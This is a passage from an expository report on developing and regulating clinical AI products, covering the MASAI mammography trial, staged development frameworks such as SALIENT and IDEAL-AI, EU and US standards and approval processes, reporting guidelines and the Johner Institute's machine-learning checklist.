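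For the invented mammogram reader, the trial might resemble MASAI, a Swedish study of AI-supported breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its main result. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the investigators randomly assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported screening or the usual reading by two radiologists, and they excluded 19 of the women from the analysis. In the AI group, the software marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it.

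The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. A high rate suggests that screening is missing tumours. The trial had a non-inferiority design, so the investigators set out to show that the interval cancer rate with AI-supported screening was no more than 20% higher than with usual screening.

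There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18. Its upper end, an 18% increase, fell just inside the 20% limit, so AI-supported screening met the test for non-inferiority. The 12% reduction could easily be due to chance, and Diagnostic Imaging (2026) quotes the investigators as saying that the study "was not powered to show superiority".

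Screening found 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group, a statistically significant difference. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer correctly got a negative result, so the extra detections did not bring more false alarms. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* summarises earlier results from the trial, which showed 29% more cancers detected and 44% less reading work for radiologists.

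The higher detection rate is less impressive than it looks. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 53,043 women in the AI group and 52,872 in the other. At the published rates, that is roughly 338 cancers found at screening against 262, and 82 interval cancers against 93. Radiologists with AI support found about 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Some of the other 65 would presumably have been found at the next screening, and finding them sooner is a benefit if earlier treatment helps. Others might never have caused symptoms. The saving in radiologists' time is easier to interpret, and since a product can qualify by cutting costs, that saving might be enough on its own for a health system to buy the software.

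MASAI also suggests that the framework's timetable is optimistic. Higgins and Madai allow up to three years for Launch, but four years and nine months passed between the trial's first enrolment and its main result. Swedish women usually return for screening after 18 months to two years, so the investigators had to wait that long for interval cancers to appear. Cancer charities and public bodies paid for the trial, but a startup with no revenue would struggle to pay for a study of this size or to leave its product unchanged until the results.

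Trials of any size are uncommon. *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* (Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu, 2025) cites reviews that found 41 randomised trials of machine learning interventions worldwide in 2022 and 86 by 2024. Abulibdeh and colleagues found no requirement in existing rules and guidance for pre-registered trials showing better patient outcomes across varied sites.

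Products that look ready can still fail at this point. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* describes a deep learning system for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, that matched specialists in a large study of stored images and then failed in Thai clinics. Poor lighting and slow internet connections caused it to reject images or time out, which disrupted the nurses' work. A few days in one of the clinics might have revealed the problem during Build, whereas more data from other hospitals might not have.

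### Software that changes after it is frozen

Rosenthal and colleagues argue that the usual sequence of training a model, locking it and then deploying it, which they call the "linear model", suits large language models badly. These systems can learn from their users' feedback, and their behaviour can change with the instructions they receive even when their parameters stay fixed. A hospital may also run many models that affect one another, so a trial of one alone would reveal little about how they work together.

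Their alternative, "dynamic deployment", lets a system keep learning in use while the hospital continuously monitors patient outcomes. This tests the software, its users and their working practices together. They point out that some early-stage drug trials have worked in a similar way for more than 30 years, with investigators changing how they assign patients to treatments as results come in. Dynamic deployment makes it harder to know which version of the software produced a result, and hospitals would have to pay for the monitoring.

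Rosenthal and colleagues accept that tasks with a predictable structure, such as diagnosis from images, have less to gain from this. The linear path is therefore still quite a good fit for a program that reads mammograms, but less so for one that drafts clinical notes, and more new products are of the second kind.

The path also changes when a company builds on a general-purpose model trained by someone else. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) divides the testing of such products into a standard evaluation of the base model and a later evaluation that depends entirely on how the product is used. Such a company can build an impressive prototype within days without any training data of its own. It still has to confirm the clinical need and test the product in several hospitals, but it may be tempted to skip both because the prototype was so quick to build.

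### Frameworks that continue into the hospital

Higgins and Madai end their three phases when a company has a product to sell. SALIENT, the hospital framework that van der Vegt and colleagues introduced in 2023, continues until staff use the system routinely. It has five stages:

1. Definition of the problem and the proposed solution.
2. A retrospective study on stored data.
3. A silent trial, in which the model runs on live or nearly live data but staff do not see its output.
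4. A small pilot in real care.
5. A large trial or full rollout.

The silent trial is the most useful addition. It shows a hospital how the model performs when data are late or missing and how many alerts it would produce, with what van der Vegt, Campbell and Zuccon (2024) call "zero patient risk". A hospital could run the mammogram reader on every new image for a few months and compare its scores with the radiologists' findings before anyone relied on them.

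SALIENT also separates four components that a team must build and then integrate: the model, its data supply, the screen staff see and the clinical workflow. The data supply and model must work together by the silent trial, but the screen can wait until the pilot. Three of SALIENT's developers have followed roughly this order with a sepsis algorithm for Queensland hospitals. In *From bytes to bedside*, Lane, Gane and colleagues report that they had finished a silent evaluation with solid results and were developing the interface.

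SALIENT treats regulation as a theme running through all five of its stages and gives certification no separate stage. That suits a hospital introducing software, but a company that wants to sell a product needs the more detailed account of certification that Higgins and Madai give. The two frameworks could be combined by placing SALIENT's silent trial and pilot between Build and the large trial in Launch.

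Other frameworks copy the way medicine tests its treatments. *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine* (Park, Jackson and colleagues, 2020) adapted the phases of drug and device trials, beginning with discovery and ending with safety and effectiveness in wider use. *From scanner to scalpel* (Saini, Jassar and colleagues, September 2026) proposed the most recent example, IDEAL-AI, which is based on surgery's IDEAL framework. IDEAL plays a similar role in surgery to trial phases for drugs. The stages of IDEAL-AI are Idea, Development, Exploration, Assessment and Long-term study.

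Saini and colleagues warn against judging an algorithm's maturity by the number of patients in its data, because developers can train a model on millions of old records without any evidence from live use. They also come closer than Higgins and Madai to setting pass marks, because they require a team to fix its criteria for continuing or stopping before it tunes the model. Their worked example is software that outlines brain tumours for surgeons. To leave Development, it must meet its pre-set technical and safety thresholds and have no catastrophic failure that the team cannot mitigate. In Exploration, surgeons and radiologists use it on live cases while the team records how often they correct or override it. In Assessment, a trial at several hospitals compares planning with and without the software, on outcomes such as how much tumour the surgeon removes and whether the patient suffers new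 neurological damage.

Under a staged framework, the development team chooses its own thresholds, and nobody outside has to approve the move from one stage to the next. A drug company, by contrast, needs a regulator's permission to begin human trials. Because staged frameworks are only advisory, even the developers who most need to stop can ignore them.

### Whether using a framework helps

None of these works compares projects that used its framework with projects that didn't. SALIENT has had the most scrutiny. *Deployment of machine learning algorithms to predict sepsis* (van der Vegt, Scott and colleagues, 2023) collected 30 articles on eight groups of sepsis algorithms in hospital use, identified 14 barriers, 26 enablers and 22 decision points, and placed them within SALIENT's stages. The paper describes this as validating the framework.

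The exercise validates SALIENT only in a limited sense. It showed that SALIENT has a place for the problems that hospitals reported, so a team using it as a checklist is unlikely to overlook an obvious one. But all 30 articles were published before SALIENT, so none of those hospitals could have been following it. The review also covered only algorithms that had reached live use, which leaves out the projects that a good framework is supposed to save. The paper that introduced SALIENT says the framework needs further validation on real deployments.

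The sepsis studies raise some doubt about whether every stage is necessary. Only two of the eight groups published a silent trial, and none published results from all four stages between a retrospective study and a rollout. The strongest results came from TREWScore, a Johns Hopkins University system. Its developers published a retrospective study of intensive care patients in 2015. The next evaluation in the review was a study at five hospitals between 2018 and 2020, in which clinicians responded to 89% of alerts and deaths from sepsis fell significantly. The developers may have run silent trials and pilots without publishing them, so the lack of publications is weak evidence that they skipped those stages. But the published successes can't show that completing every stage leads to success.

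Another group of studies in the same review supports testing in stages. A Mayo Clinic sepsis algorithm had a specificity of 96% before implementation and 80% afterwards, so it wrongly flagged 20% of patients without sepsis, up from 4%. Staff acted on most of its alerts, but deaths did not fall significantly. A silent trial might have revealed the drop in specificity before any alerts reached the wards.

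Other frameworks have less evidence to support them. *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)* (Eto, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-stage scheme for the ethics committees that review AI research. It reports that at least 21 institutions have adopted or adapted the scheme and that reviewers feel more confident. These are signs of demand, but they don't show that the committees now make better decisions. *AI for IMPACTS Framework for Evaluating the Long-Term Real-World Impacts* (Jacob, Brasier and colleagues, 2025) draws 28 criteria from 44 studies but leaves validation for later work.

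There are now so many frameworks that a founder who wants to follow the standard path first has to choose among them, which may undermine the purpose of standardising. Van der Vegt and colleagues found 20 by November 2022, five of them with no stated method behind them. *Frameworks for procurement, integration, monitoring, and evaluation of artificial intelligence tools*, a review of 25 articles, describes a continuing lack of consensus on how to implement and maintain these tools. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) grades the maturity of 8,532 registered studies on yet another scale, which has five steps and ends with semi-autonomous clinical operation.

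### The comparison with drug development

Drug development follows a standardised path, and success rates for each stage show where drugs still fail. Drug companies test a compound for safety in a small number of people (phase I), look for signs that it works in patients (phase II) and confirm the effect in large trials (phase III) before they apply for approval. Regulators enforce this sequence, and companies have had decades to learn it.

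*Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors* (2021), by the American trade association BIO and its partners, tracked drug programmes from 2011 to 2020. Of these programmes, 52.0% advanced from phase I, 28.9% from phase II and 57.8% from phase III, and regulators approved 90.6% of applications. Multiplying these rates shows that about 8% of the drugs that entered human trials reached the market.

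The biggest losses come in phase II, when companies first learn whether the drug helps patients. The path is partly meant to stop bad drugs, so a strict and effective path would also have a low overall success rate. The low rate therefore doesn't show that the path is useless. Nobody can observe how modern drug development would go without it.

A staged development path could also prevent a larger share of failures in AI than in drugs, at least until the product reaches a trial and has to show that it helps patients. Many of the failures that Higgins and Madai describe are avoidable, such as using data that the team had no right to use or training a model at a single hospital. A drug company, by contrast, usually can't discover through more careful planning that its compound doesn't work.

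### AstraZeneca's 5R framework

The drug company AstraZeneca has published before-and-after results for its own research framework. In 2011, after its productivity had been below the industry average, it revised its research strategy around five criteria: the right target, tissue, safety, patient and commercial potential. Before spending more on a drug, for example, its scientists needed good evidence that the biological target mattered in the disease and that the drug would reach the relevant tissue.

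*Impact of a five-dimensional framework on R&D productivity at AstraZeneca* (Morgan et al., 2018) reports that the share of drugs that got from candidate selection to the end of phase III rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. This is encouraging for Higgins and Madai's framework, which, like the 5R framework, lists what a team must settle before it continues. It is less encouraging for regulatory reform, because the company improved its results mainly by changing how it chose projects, within a sequence of trials that was already standard.

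The comparison has no control group, however, and AstraZeneca changed other parts of its strategy at the same time. Companies also tend to reform after unusually bad years, when some recovery is likely anyway. Drugs take so long to develop that many finishing phase III in 2012–2016 must have entered development before the reform, so the framework can't have shaped their early stages. The company's own scientists reported the results, and their measure doesn't cover approval or benefit to patients.

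As with the abandoned prototypes, the higher rate need not mean more drugs. At 4%, 100 candidates yield four drugs that complete phase III, and at 19% only 21 candidates are needed for the same four. That would still save a great deal of money, which a large company can move to its better projects, but a startup with one product has no other project to fund. If an honest review at the end of Form finds no clinical need, the startup may have to close, so its founders have a strong reason to conclude that the need exists.

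## Good-practice guidance and technical standards

Technical standards carry more weight than staged frameworks, because notified bodies usually check a company against them.

It takes four steps to make a broad legal duty something an auditor can check. The law sets an aim, and a harmonised standard or guidance document turns that aim into more specific requirements. The company then writes a procedure for meeting them. Its staff follow the procedure and record the results in the technical file, which the notified body examines.

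### One duty, from the law to the technical file

The makers of the hypothetical mammogram reader have to show that their test data represent the women they expect it to help. Chakraborty and Setty (2026), in *Navigating convergence and divergence between the EU MDR and EU AI Act*, give the example of a model trained on unrepresentative images, which can miss skin cancer on darker skin.

Article 10 of the AI Act requires training, validation and test data to be "sufficiently representative" of the intended patients, but it sets no minimum number for each kind of patient. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and kept this duty, but postponed it to August 2028 for medical devices. The MDR requires clinical evidence that the device performs as intended in its target patients, but it doesn't mention training data.

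European committees are writing separate standards on dataset quality and bias. Both were still drafts in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body. Until they are published, a company can use the internationally agreed principles of good machine learning practice. These say that clinical evaluation should use data that represent the intended patients and that test data should be independent of the training data, but they set no numerical thresholds.

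ISO 13485, the quality management standard, requires a company to write a validation plan with acceptance criteria and, where appropriate, a statistical reason for the sample size, but the company has to choose the numbers itself. For a mammography model, the plan might list the patient groups that matter, such as women with very dense breasts, and set a minimum sensitivity for each. The company should settle all this before anyone runs the model on the test set.

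Suppose the plan requires the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity to be at least 65% in women with very dense breasts. If the test set contains 20 cancers in this group and the software finds 16, its sensitivity is 80%, but the interval is 58% to 92%, so the product fails. If the software finds 64 of 80 cancers, its sensitivity is still 80%, but the interval narrows to 70% to 87%, so the product passes.

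An auditor can check most of this without being an expert in mammography, by confirming that the plan predates the test results and that the results cover every group in the plan. It is much harder to judge whether 65% was a sensible limit or whether the company left out an important group. A company could write a lenient procedure and follow it perfectly. A notified body can object, but without a published standard it has little to support its objection.

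Some of the evidence is also awkward to collect, because checking the ethnic mix of the company's test set requires data that EU law treats as especially sensitive. The amended AI Act allows companies to process such data to find and correct bias, but only if other data would not be enough. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. The company should therefore record its results in enough detail for an auditor to check them after the data are deleted.

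### What the main documents require

| Document | Edition | What the manufacturer does | Status in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13485 | 2016 | Runs a documented quality management system | Harmonised under the MDR |
| ISO 14971 | 2019 | Identifies, reduces and monitors risks | Harmonised under the MDR |
| IEC 62304 | 2006, amended 2015 | Plans, builds, tests and maintains software by a documented process | Not harmonised under the MDR |
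| Good machine learning practice | 2025 | Applies ten principles on data, testing and monitoring | Guidance only |
| EN 18286 | 2026 | Runs a quality management system that meets the AI Act | Harmonised under the AI Act |

ISO 13485 covers how a company works, including who approves a design and how the company checks its suppliers and handles complaints. A company can fully meet the standard and still make a product that no hospital needs.

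ISO 14971 covers how a company manages a device's risks. For the mammogram reader, one obvious hazard is a missed cancer. The company estimates how likely and how serious the harm would be, then compares the risk with limits it sets itself, as it does in the validation plan. If the risk is too high, the company first looks for a safer design, then for protective measures such as a second reader, and relies on warnings only as a last resort. After launch, it must revise its estimates as it learns from use. Whatever limits the company sets, the MDR also requires it to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk.

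IEC 62304 covers the software life cycle. It sorts software into three safety classes according to the harm a failure could cause, and requires more documentation for the higher classes. The company must record what the software should do, test that it does so, control each version and deal with faults. These requirements fit ordinary code better than machine learning, because much of a trained model's behaviour comes from the data, so new training data can change the product without any change to the code. The standard's version control still helps if the company applies it to datasets and trained models as well as code.

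The European Commission's June 2026 list of standards harmonised under the MDR has entries for steam sterilisers, surgical gowns and spectacle frames, but none devoted to software (European Commission, 2026). The software standard IEC 62304 was harmonised under the older directives, but following it no longer creates a legal presumption that the software meets the rules. Notified bodies still generally expect manufacturers to use it, because the MDR requires software development to reflect the state of the art.

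The principles of good machine learning practice fill some of the gaps in these older standards. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, through which regulators from the EU, the United States, Japan and elsewhere coordinate their rules, published the current ten principles in January 2025, building on a 2021 list from the American, Canadian and British regulators. One principle is that manufacturers should test how well the clinician and the software perform together, a test that very few of the American radiology devices described earlier had undergone. Another is that manufacturers should monitor a model after launch and manage the risks of retraining it. The principles are sound but too general to serve as an audit checklist.

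### Why the AI Act's standards are late

In May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act was final, the European Commission asked Europe's standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the Act's standards. Following a standard creates a legal presumption of compliance only once the standard is cited in the Official Journal. Under the Commission's request, that presumption can cover Articles 9 to 15, which include the duties on risk management, data, human oversight and cybersecurity.

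The standards were due by August 2025. In April of that year, Euronews (2025) reported that the work would run into 2026.

Disagreement was one cause. The Commission's Joint Research Centre found that the experts had trouble agreeing which new standards the Act needed and what each should cover. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Adam Leon Smith, who chairs an AI quality group called the AIQI Consortium, describes heated disputes among hundreds of experts over working methods, participation and governance. Their committee is one of the largest and most diverse in the history of European standards. Wide participation makes it harder for a few large companies to write the rules, but it also slows the work.

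Another reason, according to Smith, is that the Commission wanted standards in areas with no established practice. This is harder to fix, because a committee can speed up its procedures but can't write down the accepted way to measure a model's bias if researchers haven't agreed on one. If it hurries, it risks setting a standard too early.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up their work on delayed standards, with a target of the last quarter of 2026 (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). They gave six of the most delayed drafts to a small group of experts. Each draft would still go out for public comment, known as the enquiry, but if the outcome was positive, the organisations would skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next version. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that the plan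 could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. The plan also means that a company building its procedures around a first edition should expect a second one fairly soon.

The first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, came out in July 2026. It changes less for makers of medical devices than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) claims when it says "This standard changes everything". Most of these makers already have a quality management system under ISO 13485, and the amended AI Act lets them add the Act's requirements to that system instead of building a second one. EN 18286 mainly serves the quality management requirements in Article 17, so it doesn't settle how the mammogram company should show that its data are representative under Article 10.

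The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission checks whether each published standard accurately reflects the law before submitting its reference to the Official Journal. According to Digital Policy Alert, CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and the Journal published the decision citing it on 14 October, 94 days later.

The other standards will not all be ready by the end of 2026. The drafts on risk management (CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management*, 2026) and cybersecurity went out for enquiry in May. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date for the cybersecurity standard. If the Commission takes another 94 days to cite it, companies can rely on it from mid-April 2027. In July 2026, the standards on logging, transparency, human oversight and conformity assessment were also still drafts.

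The standards that would most help clinical AI companies will probably take the longest to arrive. The July 2026 amendment requires the Commission to request standards that cover the AI Act and laws such as the MDR together, which could reduce duplicate testing and paperwork. Under the amendment, however, these should build on the harmonised standards already published under each law, and most of the AI Act's standards don't exist yet. The Commission must also publish guidelines by August 2027 on fitting the Act's requirements into existing risk and quality systems.

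In May 2026, Leal, Kohan and Yap complained in *Harnessing AI for Health and Economic Competitiveness* that support for developers was arriving later than the duties it was meant to help them meet. Roche and Philips, which sell products covered by these rules, funded the work, but the published dates support the complaint. The postponement two months later eased the problem by giving the committees more time.

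In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more transparency in how EU AI standards are written. Transparency matters because a harmonised standard can in practice determine what a vague phrase such as "sufficiently representative" means, and no parliament votes on it.

### Changing a model after approval

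The United States has a more developed approach to software updates. In January 2021, the FDA published an action plan for medical software that uses machine learning. The agency promised a way to approve planned model changes in advance, support for good machine learning practice, more transparency for users, better methods for detecting bias, and pilot projects on monitoring products in real use.

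The plan produced mixed results. The FDA helped write principles for good machine learning practice in 2021 and for transparency in 2024. In December 2022, Congress explicitly authorised the agency to approve planned changes to devices, and the FDA issued final guidance on these changes two years later. It made less progress on monitoring, and in September 2025 was still asking the public how best to measure the performance of AI devices in use.

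The FDA calls an advance plan for changes a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits it with the application for the product itself, and it has three parts:

- A description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make.
- A protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it and releasing the update.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes.

Suppose the mammogram company wants its software to read images from a new make of scanner. Its plan might allow retraining on those images if the new version finds at least as many cancers in a reserved test set as the old one and raises no more false alarms. If the FDA authorises the plan and the new version passes, the company can release the update without another application, but it must record what it did. The plan does not cover releasing a version that fails or using the software for a different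 purpose.

This suits software well because the regulator reviews the method once instead of every version, but it depends on a good protocol. A company that keeps retraining and testing on the same images until a version passes may get that pass by chance, as the team with 20 useless models could. The protocol should therefore limit the number of attempts or require fresh test data.

The process for the same update is less certain in the EU. Under the MDR, the company has to tell its notified body about substantial changes, and the notified body decides whether to assess them before release. The regulation has no detailed equivalent of the American plan. The AI Act comes closer. Changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as a substantial modification if the provider described them in the original technical documentation and the notified body assessed them. The company would then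 not need a new assessment under the AI Act, but it would still need to check whether the MDR required one.

The postponement of the AI Act creates another difficulty. A product already on the market when the new duties begin is exempt from them unless its design changes significantly, in which case the whole product must meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. This exemption protects old products from sudden new costs, but it also gives their makers a reason not to change them. The mammogram company, for example, might put off a useful improvement in 2028 to avoid the paperwork.

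### What one country's approval is worth in another

Neither an FDA clearance nor a CE mark allows a company to sell its product in both the United States and the EU, but the company can reuse much of the work behind each one. Since February 2026, the FDA's rules on quality management have incorporated ISO 13485, so one quality system can largely serve both markets. The FDA also recognises ISO 14971 and IEC 62304. A good clinical study can support applications in both places if its patients resemble those in each market.

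Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States go further by accepting a shared audit of a manufacturer's quality management system. The EU is only an observer in this programme. Australia's regulator also accepts EU certificates and FDA decisions as evidence for its own decisions, although it can ask for more. Great Britain still accepts CE-marked devices after leaving the EU, under arrangements that ministers have extended several times.

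Mutual recognition arrangements can end for reasons unrelated to safety. The EU and Switzerland used to recognise each other's device certificates. In May 2021, after wider political talks had stalled, the EU did not update the agreement to cover the MDR. Swiss manufacturers then needed a representative inside the EU to keep selling there, although their products had not changed. Switzerland continued to accept devices certified in the EU.

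Recognising another regulator's approval saves companies money and could bring products to small countries sooner, but it can't make up for weak evidence in the original approval. Most FDA clearances aren't backed by patient-outcome studies, so a hospital in a country that accepts them would still be wise to run a silent trial on its own patients.

### Reporting guidelines

Hospitals and health authorities usually depend on published studies to judge a product. Reporting guidelines are checklists of what a paper should contain. SPIRIT-AI covers the protocols of trials that test AI, and CONSORT-AI covers the reports of their results. Both were published in 2020 as additions to older checklists for trials in general. They require researchers to state which version of the algorithm they tested, how they chose and handled its input data, how clinicians used the output and what errors occurred.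 TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist for studies that develop or test prediction models, with or without machine learning.

If a paper doesn't give the software's version number, a hospital considering a purchase can't tell whether the trial tested the version now on sale.

Adherence to CONSORT-AI looks good on average. Martindale and colleagues (2024), in *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions with the CONSORT-AI reporting guidelines*, examined 65 trials and found that the median trial reported 90% of the items. But researchers often left out the algorithm version and whether others could access the software or its code. Plana and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Clinical Trials of Machine Learning Interventions in Health Care*, found that none of 41 trials met every item. In 38, the researchers did not assess how the system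 handled poor-quality or missing data. The two results are compatible, because a trial can meet most of the checklist and still miss the items specific to AI.

Reporting is much worse in the earlier studies from which most products start. *Completeness of reporting of clinical prediction models developed using supervised machine learning* (Andaur Navarro and colleagues, 2022) examined 152 studies and found that the median study met only 39% of the items in the original TRIPOD checklist. TRIPOD+AI was not yet available to the researchers, but the original checklist already required basic information about patients and methods. The new version may improve reporting, though extra requirements won't help much if authors ignore the old ones.

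It is unclear how much of the good reporting in trials is due to CONSORT-AI. Only 10 of the 65 trials in Martindale and colleagues' review mentioned using it, and only three of the 52 journals that published them explicitly endorsed or required it. Many of the researchers may have reported well because they were experienced trialists. In medicine more generally, though, a 2012 Cochrane review by Turner and colleagues found somewhat more complete reporting in journals that endorsed the original CONSORT checklist.

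No study has shown that better reporting leads to better clinical AI products. It could do so indirectly, by helping buyers reject weak products and helping other researchers find mistakes, and that seems likely to justify the small effort of filling in a checklist. But even a perfectly reported trial can describe a useless product, and a checklist can improve a trial's design only if the researchers read it when they write the protocol.

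### Too many guidelines

Guidelines and standards have multiplied, as staged frameworks have. Kolbinger and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting guidelines in medical artificial intelligence*, counted 26 reporting guidelines published between 2009 and 2023. These overlapped on basic matters such as study design but differed on much else. According to the Luxembourg data sheet, the European AI standards committee has 18 published documents and 35 forthcoming. Its international counterpart has 44 published and 48 forthcoming. Some of these cover narrow technical subjects and do not compete with each other, but a small company still has to work out which ones apply.

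Advice on documentation is similarly scattered. Brereton, Malik and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence Model Documentation in Translational Science*, found no consensus on best practice for documenting clinical AI. They argue that better documentation would help products reach patients, but their review of 21 papers didn't test this. A common response to such gaps is to write new documents. Jenko, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025), for example, reviewed existing rules and guidance, then proposed further questionnaires for developers and for the organisations that use their products.

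Authors can keep adding guidelines because most are voluntary. ISO 13485, by contrast, became a common standard because regulators on both sides of the Atlantic built it into their rules, which gives companies that want to sell medical devices a strong reason to use it. Journals could give researchers a similar reason to follow CONSORT-AI by refusing to publish trials that omit the algorithm version.

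## Who advises developers on regulation in Europe

In the United States, a company that can't tell which rules apply to its product can ask the FDA, which also decides whether the product may go on sale. No single office in the EU does both jobs, and several bodies share the work of regulating devices. Higgins and Madai mistake the European Medicines Agency for Europe's device regulator, which is easy to do because the Agency evaluates many new medicines for the whole EU.

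| Body | Main job | What a developer can get from it | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notified body | Assesses products and issues certificates | An account of the evidence and documents it expects | May not help to design the product |
| National authority | Supervises companies and products on the market | Its reading of the law | Does not issue the certificate |
| Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) | Agrees guidance for the whole EU | Published guidance | The guidance is not binding |
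| European Medicines Agency | Supports panels of medical and scientific experts | The panels' advice on some high-risk devices | Does not certify devices |

A developer depends most on the notified body, because all but the lowest-risk products need its certificate. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), there are 51 notified bodies under the MDR, and their practices diverge. In the BioMed Alliance's *Review of the EU medical device regulations* (2025), 35 European medical societies warn that manufacturers of similar devices may get different results from different notified bodies. They add that no public source shows which notified bodies have expertise in a rare type of device.

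National authorities can help with general questions. For example, Germany's federal device authority, BfArM, has an innovation office that advises developers. However, a notified body doesn't have to agree with the office's advice.

The Agency has provided the secretariat for the expert panels since 2022. The panels review notified bodies' assessments of the clinical evidence for certain high-risk devices. They also advise manufacturers, mainly those with class III devices or class IIb devices that give or remove medicines. The hypothetical mammogram reader would probably be a class IIb device that doesn't give or remove medicines, so its makers couldn't get this advice.

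The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) consists of representatives of the national authorities, and the Commission chairs it. Its guidance carries weight because the authorities that supervise the market agreed on it, but they have to find wording that all of them can accept. The MDCG's *FAQ on Interplay between MDR/IVDR and the AI Act* (2025) explains that both laws can apply to the same product and that one notified body may assess it under both. In BVMed's *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der EU-Kommission zu Hochrisiko-KI-Systemen* (2025), German industry associations welcomed the aims of these laws but pointed to overlaps between them.

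### The Johner Institute's guideline

Some of the most detailed advice came from the Johner Institute, Christian Johner's private consultancy for device manufacturers. *Guideline for Manufacturers of Medical Devices using Machine Learning* (Johner and Molnar, 2019) provides a checklist for manufacturers and their auditors. Johner and Christoph Molnar, who worked at LMU Munich, wrote it with Andreas Purde and Abtin Rad of the notified body TÜV SÜD, the lawyer Christian Dierks, and two people from the AI company Merantix.

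They wrote the guideline because the law had no specific requirements for machine learning and no harmonised standard covered it. They expected such standards to take years and intended the guideline only as a stopgap, but there is still no harmonised standard for machine learning under the MDR.

An auditor can mark each item on the checklist as met or not met. Most items cover how the company works, because the authors thought testing the finished product was not enough to ensure safety. The mammogram company, for instance, would have to state its medical aim in numbers. In one of the guideline's examples, 95% of radiologists should be able to detect a cancer with the software's help, so the algorithm needs a sensitivity of 97%. The company would also have to justify the amount of data it used, show that its developers had no access to the test data, and explain why it didn't choose a simpler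 model that people can interpret.

Other items cover mistakes a small team could easily miss. One is label leakage, where the data contain an accidental clue to the answer, like the unusual scanner in the earlier mammogram example. Another is mislabelling by people who are tired or careless. Johner and Molnar suggest mixing in images whose correct label the company already knows, and warn that paying people per item can give them the wrong incentive.

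The checklist also covers the period after launch. The company should plan how to check whether patients still resemble those in the training data, and whether radiologists have started relying on the software instead of looking at the images themselves.

### How notified bodies took up the guideline

In July 2021, Madai and Higgins expected regulatory bodies, especially in Europe, to take up the Johner guideline. IG-NB, the association of German notified bodies, had already published a very similar questionnaire on AI in medical devices in November 2020, a year after the guideline. In 2024, IG-NB replaced it with a joint version, *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices*, written with Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies.

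According to the Johner Institute's *Regulatory requirements for medical devices with machine learning*, the notified bodies based both questionnaires on the institute's guideline. The institute has an interest in claiming this, and the joint questionnaire doesn't list the guideline among its references, but the similar wording of the questionnaire and the guideline leaves little doubt. Both state, in almost the same sentence, that safety requires a "process-oriented approach". Under both, the manufacturer should also list all roles "directly or indirectly concerned with AI". In places the notified bodies call their own questionnaire "the guideline".

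Purde and Rad helped write both documents. According to an article on PresseBox, TÜV SÜD also helped compile the German checklist. An English version of the checklist is on the Johner Institute's website.

The notified bodies also linked almost every question to a provision of the MDR or a clause in a standard, so a company can see why an auditor might ask it. The 2024 questionnaire has nine items on clinical evaluation, up from two in the guideline. One is whether results from one group of patients also apply to others.

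The notified bodies also relaxed some items. Johner and Molnar wanted the instructions for use to describe the training data, but the notified bodies ask for this only "if useful".

The notified bodies do not currently consider products that keep learning in use "certifiable" unless the manufacturer ensures they operate safely within the limits it has validated. The MDR does not explicitly ban self-learning software, so a company that read only the regulation could spend years developing a product that no notified body would certify.

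The questionnaire is voluntary, and the notified bodies don't claim that it is complete. But a company would be unwise to ignore it, since it shows what the auditor is likely to ask. The Johner Institute calls it a "must read" for this reason. The 2024 version doesn't cover the specific requirements of the AI Act, which the notified bodies left for a later revision.

Johner and Molnar's guideline also went to a January 2020 meeting of an international focus group on AI for health, run by the World Health Organization and the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Johner later helped edit the group's own guidance for manufacturers and regulators, *Good practices for health applications of machine learning* (Oala, Johner and colleagues, 2022).

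### When a consultancy writes the checklist

The main benefit was speed. The guideline came out more than six and a half years before EN 18286, the first of the AI Act's standards. Johner and his co-authors had hoped to finish even sooner, by July 2019, and accepted that they couldn't reach agreement with everyone in that time. A formal standards committee can't so easily go ahead without broad agreement.

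The guideline was also free, which matters to a small team that would have to buy the ISO standards. The authors published it on GitHub, a code-sharing website, so readers could follow each change to the text, and they allowed others to build on it for non-commercial purposes.

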